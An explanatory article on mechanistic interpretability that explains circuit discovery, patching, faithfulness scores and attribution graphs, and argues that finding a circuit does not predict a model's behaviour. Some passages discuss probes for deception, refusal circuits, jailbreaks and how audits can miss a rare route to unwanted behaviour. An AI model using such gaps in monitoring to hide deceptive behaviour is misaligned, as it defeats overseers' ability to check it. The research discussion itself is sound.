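# Why finding a circuit does not establish what a model will do

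## What is a circuit, and how is one found?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers look for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, and they call a connected set of such parts a circuit. How much a circuit lets them infer about the model's future behaviour is an open question. For example, they may know which parts of a language model produce its refusals of harmful requests without knowing whether it will refuse the next one.

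The field exists because nobody writes these computations by hand. Engineers design the training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can work out just by looking at them. Engineers can test the finished model, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives better prediction of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as one reason to study mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the jobs that most need mechanistic methods.

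### The transformer as a graph

Today's chat assistants run on transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, while the stream itself does no processing. Each transformer layer has several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The heads move information between token positions, and the MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately.

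Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after L layers is a plain sum:

h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h₀ is the initial list of numbers for the token, and each other term is what one layer's heads or MLP added. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

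Because outputs add up, a head in layer 9 can take input directly from a head in layer 2, whatever lies between them. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP layers, along with the model's input and output, and an edge runs from each node to every later one that can take its output as input. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so its graph has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, plus the input and the output. A circuit is a subgraph (some of the nodes and edges) that researchers propose is responsible for a particular behaviour.

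In this work, "behaviour" means only what the model outputs on a stated range of inputs, as measured by a stated score. The mechanism is the computation that produces this behaviour, and a circuit is a proposed description of that mechanism.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

Researchers start with a behaviour simple enough to score. Wang and colleagues chose a task they called indirect object identification. It uses unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct completion is "Mary". The score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so a positive score means that the model gives the correct name the higher logit.

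The next step is to build a dataset. Wang and colleagues generated theirs by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt also needs a contrasting version that removes or changes the information of interest and keeps everything else the same. Their contrasting prompts used three unrelated names instead of the original two, so no name occurred twice and the sentence had no single right answer.

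The choice of contrasting prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads, paired with the same prompt about Joe Biden. Comparing the two can reveal components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that mark the answer as a country or the subject as a political leader, because those do the same thing in both prompts. For the sentence about Mary and John, swapping the order of the first two names in the contrasting prompt makes the experiment about the names' positions, while introducing new names and keeping the grammar makes it about which names they are.

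With the prompts ready, researchers intervene on the model. The standard method is activation patching. (An activation is the set of numbers that a component produces on a particular input.) Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break it into three runs, which a factual prompt can illustrate:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome". The researcher saves every activation.
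2. In the corrupt run, the model processes "The Louvre is in" and favours "Paris". The researcher saves these activations too.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the prompts again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the other run. Everything downstream of that component then proceeds as usual.

If pasting one component's activation from the Louvre run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the third run for each component.

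Noising pastes corrupt values into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising pastes clean values into the corrupt run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. Suppose that a component C produces the right output only if A and B both supply the right input. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising only one of them does not restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupt. If either A or B would be enough alone, the results reverse, and noising them one at a time misses both. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore overlook parts of a circuit.

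Patching a whole component changes everything that depends on it. To test one edge, researchers use path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves the sender's other connections unchanged.

Ablation is related to patching but cruder. It tests what the model does without a component, and the researcher must choose what to replace that component with.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning to the network. Later components may depend on the usual average value, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results.
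- Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over some set of prompts. It removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. An averaged head may still signal that there is a name at this position, but no longer which name.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation from a different prompt. This is noising under another name. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it to the other two, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to states it normally enters.

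Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared scores and corruption methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and found that changing them could lead to different interpretations of the same model.

The next step is to keep the connections, or edges, that matter. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the following workflow as standard. The researcher scores each edge's importance on each prompt and averages the scores over the dataset. The circuit is then the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces enough of the behaviour on held-out prompts, where "enough" usually means a faithfulness of at least 80%.

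Faithfulness compares the circuit, running with the rest of the model ablated, to the full model:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

In this formula m is the behaviour's score, such as the logit difference. G is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Suppose that the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Then

f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80

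so the circuit recovers 80% of the distance between an empty model and the whole one. The scale does not stop at 0 and 1. A circuit scores above 1 if it outperforms the full model, which can happen when the ablation removes components that were working against the answer, and below 0 if it does worse than nothing at all. A high value shows that the circuit can reproduce the score on these prompts under this kind of ablation, which is weaker than showing that the model itself works that way.

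The remaining step is to interpret the circuit, because a list of heads and edges explains little until someone works out what each part does. Until recently, researchers did this painstakingly by hand.

### A worked example from 2022

Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 Small includes all these steps. Across 100,000 sentences, the full model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

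The researchers worked backwards from the output. They path-patched the direct connection from every head to the logits and found three heads, in layers 9 and 10, for which corrupting this connection sharply lowered the score. These heads attended mostly to "Mary". To check whether the heads copy any name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers therefore called these heads name movers. They then looked for whatever steers the name movers towards "Mary" and away from "John", found four heads in layers 7 and 8, and repeated the procedure on those.

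The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group of heads | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous token heads |
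| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name to which they attend |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

Stripped of its heads, the algorithm is short: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which Wang and colleagues reported as 87% of its performance. (They divided by the full score without subtracting an empty-circuit baseline. By that reckoning the invented circuit above would get 3.3 / 4.0, or about 83%, and not 80%, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.)

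The researchers never ablated the MLP layers when they tested the circuit, so the 87% is the result for 26 heads running with all the MLP layers intact. The circuit does not describe what those layers contribute, yet the model could not do the task with every MLP layer after the first knocked out.

### How discovery works now

The 2022 circuit is still a standard test case, but few people would look for a circuit that way today. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automated the search. It starts at the output and moves backwards through the graph, patching one edge at a time and deleting every edge whose effect on the score falls below a chosen threshold. Each edge needs a separate run of the model, so the compute required grows quickly with the size of the graph.

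Edge attribution patching needs much less compute because it estimates the effects. For each edge, it multiplies the difference in the edge's activation between the clean and corrupt prompts by the sensitivity of the score to a small change in that activation. This sensitivity is a gradient, the same quantity that is used in training, and a single backward pass computes it for all edges. According to Barez and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score the whole graph. The method is less accurate because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping in an activation from another prompt may be a large change. A refinement called EAP-IG reduces this error by using gradients from several points between the two prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average results on MIB, a benchmark for methods of this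 kind. Other methods use training to learn which edges they can switch off without changing the behaviour. They tend to find smaller circuits, but the result can depend on settings such as the learning rate.

These methods all return a subgraph of attention heads and MLP layers, and most of those components do many unrelated jobs. Attribution graphs are meant to avoid this problem. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of a model's MLP layers using features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and a penalty during training ensures that only a few of the millions of features are active at any token. Swapping in the transcoder for the MLP layers produces a replacement model whose parts people can label.

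For each prompt, the researchers then add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly, and freeze the attention patterns, meaning where each head attends. This makes the interactions between features linear, so the graph can show how much each active feature contributes to each later one. Pruning cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten. In one graph, for a small Google model completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas lead to features that promote "Austin", while other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin.

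These graphs leave a good deal unexplained, as their makers acknowledge. One problem is that the replacement model is a different model from the original. Without the error correction, the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model matched the original's top next token on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. (The set was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.) With the correction, the outputs match by construction, but the two networks may still reach them in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by altering features in the original model. At a coarse level, the original mostly responded as the graphs implied. When they made matching alterations in both networks, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the layers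 that followed.

Graphs made with frozen attention don't explain why a model attends to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", a model can supply "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there, which is the interesting part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to add this information.

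The transcoder's errors also appear in the graph, as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. In one case Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so the researchers could see refusal features at the end but could not trace what had activated them. The graph also omits inactive features by default, even when their inactivity explains the output.

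Finally, each graph covers one prompt. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Two careful methods, one older and one newer, produced noticeably different descriptions of the same behaviour in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model favours completions above 11. Earlier work had traced this to neurons in the MLP layers that suppress lower years and promote higher ones. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the behaviour with an attribution graph. Without the laborious experiments of the original study, Goodfire recovered features that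 favour larger numbers, but several looked more like entries in a lookup table than like a comparison. One had an effect only when the starting year was 11, and another promoted even numbers. Goodfire suggests that selecting features from a single prompt may have let in distractors.

### Circuit, feature, direction and probe

Ameisen and colleagues note that the literature uses "circuit" to mean many different things. Discussions of safety use the word even more broadly, and "deception circuit" may mean any of four objects.

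A circuit, in the sense used so far, has parts and connections and describes how information flows from input to output. A feature is at most one node in a circuit. By Barez and colleagues' definition, a pattern counts as a feature only if it correlates with a concept and strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour associated with that concept.

A direction is a single line in the space of activations along which some property varies. Researchers often find one by averaging the model's activations over each of two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtracting one average from the other. Adding the direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs is called steering. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not how the model arrives at that direction on an ordinary input, or whether other internal structures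 would have the same effect.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect some property, without intervening on the model. For example, they might train a probe to predict, from activations inside GPT-2 Small, which name in a sentence occurs twice. If it succeeded, that would show that the information is present at that point in the network. The 2022 circuit also specifies which heads put the information there and which heads use it.

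Many claims about deception rest on probes, so they are claims about detection. The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

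AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases. Using the detector also requires a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and that threshold determines the false positive rate, the share of negative cases wrongly flagged. When the target is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, a detector that catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1% will also flag 99 of the 9,900 honest conversations, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

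## What must hold before a circuit can tell us what a model will do?

Researchers look for circuits partly to predict what a model will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. A circuit can serve those other goals, for instance by helping an engineer fix a fault, without enabling anyone to predict the model's behaviour.

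Finding a circuit C for behaviour B is not enough to predict that the model will do B. Nor is disabling C, or looking for such a circuit and finding none, enough to predict that the model will never do B.

### The chain of premises

To get from the finding to "the model will do B", all of the following must hold:

1. C reproduces B on the tested inputs.
2. C is the mechanism that the model really uses on those inputs, and not just a set of parts that can produce the same score.
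3. The researchers read C correctly, so its parts do what their labels say.
4. The same mechanism runs on inputs that nobody tested.
5. No other mechanism produces, overrides or suppresses B.
6. Later training leaves all this unchanged.

Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion only a 53% chance. The premises probably aren't independent, since a circuit that the model doesn't use on the tested inputs is unlikely to run on others, so the 53% only illustrates how quickly confidence falls as premises are added. The interpretation of C determines which new inputs a researcher expects C to handle. If a supposed detector of harmful requests actually detects a few alarming words, the forecast fails on a harmful request that avoids those words. The prediction that the model will never do B depends most on the premise that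 no other mechanism produces B.

A standard circuit study tests whether C reproduces B on the study's inputs, and gathers some evidence that the model uses C and that the labels are right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for such studies: sufficiency, necessity, a small circuit, robustness on held-out data, causal interventions, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds or arbitrary pruning choices. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, adds a check that a random subgraph of the same size does not work equally well. Neither list covers later training. Held-out prompts often come from the same templates as the rest, so they often don't test unfamiliar inputs. Ablating the circuit can expose a rival mechanism only if that mechanism is active on the study's prompts.

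Studies can wrongly confirm even the premise that they do test. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined claims of the form "some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time" in six models of GPT-2 Small's size. They moved the threshold so that the claims were false by half a percentage point, then tested them as researchers commonly do, by measuring the success rate on a batch of prompts and comparing it with the threshold. This procedure accepted the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. When there are many candidate sets, one of them can easily pass the threshold by chance.

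### Existing, active, contributing, deciding

People often confuse four claims about a mechanism. Suppose a model refuses a request if its logit for refusing exceeds its logit for complying.

- The refusal mechanism *exists* if the trained network produces a refusal through it on at least one input. One example is enough to show this.
- It is *active* on a given input if its components respond there as they do when the mechanism is working. Researchers can check by reading the activations.
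- It *contributes* to the output if altering it on that input changes the score, which takes an intervention to establish.
- It *decides* the output if altering it changes which answer wins.

Suppose that a refusal mechanism adds 2.0 to the logit for refusing, a mechanism for following the user's instructions adds 3.0 to the logit for complying, and everything else cancels out. The model complies, even though the refusal mechanism is active and contributes to the output. If the instruction-following mechanism adds only 1.5 on the next request, the model refuses, although the refusal mechanism's contribution hasn't changed. Whether a mechanism determines the output therefore depends on all the other contributions to the logits. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the negative name movers lower the logit for the correct name, but the model still nearly always gives that name.

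*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions from neuroscience. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, whereas permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so judging the silenced region by the immediate effect overstates what it does. The effect of ablating a component in a neural network likewise reflects both what the component was doing and how the rest of the network reacts to losing it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) concludes that showing a component matters to the behaviour,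 carries decodable information and has a reversible ablation effect is not enough to justify a label for its role.

### From "some" to "all" or "none"

One positive case can show that a mechanism exists, since that is a claim about at least one input, but it can't show that the model will do B or that it will never do B. The first prediction requires the mechanism to be active and determine the output on every input of some kind. The second is broader still, because it requires that no mechanism produce B on any input.

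He and colleagues measured how many more interventions it takes to establish a universal claim. In seven instruction-tuned models, they tested 223 claims that some set of at most k attention heads suffices for a task, and established 220 of them with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. One working set is enough to establish such a claim, whereas the universal claim that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Even these universal claims cover only attention heads, on prompts for one task.

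Claims that a model lacks a circuit are also hard to support because researchers rarely examine the whole model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit. The circuit may be in the other 70%. They would have the team report only that it found none in the part it searched, such as the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, which is a much weaker claim than that none exists.

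### A route that one prompt in 10,000 takes

Suppose that a model has two routes to some unwanted behaviour. Researchers find the common one and disable it. The other is active on 1 prompt in 10,000, and decides the output whenever it is active. If the researchers study 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use, the chance that none of them activates the second route is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

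so they miss it about 90% of the time. After release, a million uses would meet it about 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 times.

Even the 10% of studies that do sample such a prompt may not detect the circuit's failure on it. The usual workflow averages each edge's importance over the dataset. If an edge matters on only one prompt in 1,000, its average importance is a thousandth of its importance on that prompt, which is probably below the cutoff for including it in the circuit. If every prompt carries equal weight, a circuit that explains none of the model's behavior on that prompt but all of it on the others still has an average faithfulness of 99.9%.

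The calculation also assumes, generously, that the study's prompts are a random sample of what users will send. Wang and colleagues built theirs from 15 templates. If no sentence built from a set of templates can activate the second route, testing a million of them won't reveal it. Real use is more varied, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out, and some users will search for the rare route on purpose. Full access to the model's weights doesn't remove the difficulty, because nobody can run every possible prompt.

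### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one below. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this ladder to claims about model internals, with refusal as their example. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.)

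| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do these activations go with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does changing these activations change refusal? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
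| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Most circuit studies supply interventional evidence. If patching one head in GPT-2 Small changes the answer from one name to the other, the head affects the task under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that the head is the mechanism, since other paths may have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues describe the discovered circuit as one member of a class of explanations that the experiments cannot distinguish, so calling it "the circuit" implies that the class has only one member.

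Joshi and colleagues also treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, which is stricter than the usual practice of testing it by noising. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but on Joshi and colleagues' account, this tests the counterfactual only if the researcher has specified what else stays fixed. For example, whether GPT-2 Small would still have answered "Mary" without its name movers may depend on whether the researcher lets the backup heads take over or freezes them.

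Evidence from any of the three rungs is not enough to predict what a model will do on new prompts. A counterfactual about one prompt does not establish what would happen on another, and an average effect over one set of prompts may not hold for a different set. Researchers in causal inference use the term transportability for the question of when an effect measured in one setting holds in another. Answering it requires evidence or assumptions about how the settings differ, however good the evidence about the original setting is.

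In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the evidence behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5% were worded in a way that could imply a stronger causal claim than the method supported, and circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate. The figure is uncertain because language models did most of the annotation, and the scoring counted "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper qualified it later. Recoding such conventional phrases lowers the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were sound.

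### The case for starting from behaviour

If experiments on a model's parts don't settle what it will do in other contexts, one response is to observe it there, as Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They focus on research that looks inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions. A typical study trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then treats what the probe finds as a candidate for belief. Friedman and Duede object that the model might only *accept* the statements, that is, rely on them for the task at hand. Beliefs and acceptances can both guide output across many topics, so a successful probe is compatible with either. But beliefs respond to evidence, while acceptances shift with the practical stakes, so a researcher has to observe the system in many contexts to see which pattern it follows.

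They take an example from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field, and researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers did not realise that prey produce narrow, local signals until they watched the fish catch prey. When they tested signals like these, they found a filtering mechanism that the whole-body signals would never have revealed. A circuit study that uses only short, isolated prompts could miss mechanisms in the same way.

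Friedman and Duede would therefore vary a model's training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and the length of the preceding conversation. They favour severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. One of their examples is an experiment in which Geng and colleagues found, without looking inside the models, that models changed both their stated views and their choices of action after debating a subject or reading about it.

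The argument works well against inferring a mental state from a probe, but less well against circuit research on narrow tasks, which starts with a measured behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) had already called the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading at best, because researchers learn which mechanisms to look for by studying behaviour. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work is worth pursuing. They also concede that behaviour in one context need not hold in another, so their own programme still has to infer what a model will do on untested inputs from what it did on tested ones.

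### Uses that do not need a forecast

Behavioural testing can miss the rare route, just as the circuit study did. A thousand random test conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small trial and then reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Behavioural tests need fewer premises because they measure the output directly, and running a prompt usually takes less work than analysing one. The advantage of mechanistic work is that once researchers know a second route exists, they can search for inputs that activate it instead of waiting for one to turn up.

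Much of what people want from interpretability needs only the modest kind of claim. An engineer debugging a known failure, for example, already has the input and needs to find out what went wrong on it. Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that it could expose a faulty mechanism behind outputs that look fine, provided interpretability produces claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Joshi and colleagues accept that a method that happens to work may be enough for exploration, but say that anyone relying on it in a safety-critical system has to ask when it will stop working.

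Circuits are also a source of hypotheses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, takes the view that findings about refusal can generate tests of whether a safeguard holds up against other attacks or in later versions of a model, but do not certify the model as safe. A refusal circuit, for example, suggests testing harmful requests that do not activate it.

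## Is a circuit that passes its tests the model's own mechanism?

A high faithfulness score doesn't show which set of parts the model uses, because several sets may reproduce its behaviour on the same prompts. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations allow only one value for it. In the networks that researchers have searched most thoroughly, circuits are not identifiable.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

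In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. A network could compute "x or y" and "x and y", then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. It could also compute "x but not y" and "y but not x", then output 1 if either is true. To explain the network, researchers have to say which algorithm it runs and which neurons carry out each step.

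Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by enumerating every subgraph and running each one as its own network. They found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then searched each circuit for ways of labeling its neurons as logic gates, and found 45,543 labelings consistent with the activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might be carrying out the intermediate steps. A mapping from steps to neurons counted as perfect only if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network gave the same output. They found 159 perfect mappings in all, including at least one for each algorithm.

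As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. (These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation.) No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Choosing by simplicity did not single out one explanation either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a circuit has few chances to fail the test. More demanding behaviour does seem to reduce the number of valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number fell as they added gates, up to about four. Language models do far more than this, and the researchers accept that the problem might not apply to them. The largest network they examined distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few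 layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, but the earlier layers were too large to search.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in real language models. They studied five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target.

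The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran the ACDC search on five models, using three separately generated datasets for each of the five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

By the usual standards, these were good circuits. Each outperformed 100 random subgraphs with the same number of edges. In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to below 0.5%.

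The circuits also seemed to show that the models handle rare words differently. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words had more edges. Circuits from the same band were also slightly more alike than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, for example, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The difference is statistically reliable, and a researcher who compared only the edges could conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

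Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing edges had different functions. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. If those extra edges were specialised for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. But they improved performance on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

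They also pasted the residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the four larger models, the output followed the pasted activations at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization": the circuits look different but do the same work. (Frequency did have one real effect, which was that the models settled on their answer in later layers when the words were rare.)

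Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet these circuits did about equally well on one another's test data. Removing any one circuit destroyed the behaviour, presumably because this also removed the edges it shared with the others. The necessity test therefore can't show that every edge in a circuit is necessary.

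A common way of scoring circuits hides the problem by crediting a circuit with information that travels along edges it doesn't contain. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions this way, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97% in the largest model and by 22 percentage points in the smallest.

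To check that the method could detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. The model copies an answer from the prompt under one rule, and under the other it uses only the first token and the query to give an answer it memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads impaired only the copying and ablating MLP layers impaired only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

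The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared only 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

That control used small models built for the purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show whether their method would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained model. Their main results cover one model family and one kind of input variation. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again had different structures but the same function. However, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

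The study could also have missed finer distinctions. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so it can't detect whether two bands use the same edge at different positions. The researchers also didn't look for specialised features inside a component. In the copying task, edges helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. That advantage disappeared under zero ablation, which suggests that it came from the ablation method, although zero ablation also left the larger models close to chance. The researchers claim only that a structural difference is not enough to establish a separate mechanism, not that every such difference is spurious.

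### Scores that depend on the test

Two papers from 2024 had already questioned how researchers score circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure on Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing sentences with the right name.

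The original score of 87% came from ablating whole nodes by replacing their values with averages. But Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at particular positions, which matches the original hypothesis more closely, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores.

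Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing gives

((3 + 2) / 2) / ((4 + 1) / 2) = 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%

Dividing first and then averaging gives

(3/4 + 2/1) / 2 = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

If the circuit's and the model's outputs are each averaged across prompts before being compared, the circuit can get a perfect score without matching the model on any individual prompt, because its errors can cancel out. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that comparing the outputs on each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores, and that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

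Sometimes two procedures disagree because they test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly how the transformer works. One such program calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. An attention head in the compiled model uses the input only to get each token's position, and the positions are the same in every prompt. The edge from the input to this head looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the position information with an identical copy from another prompt, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

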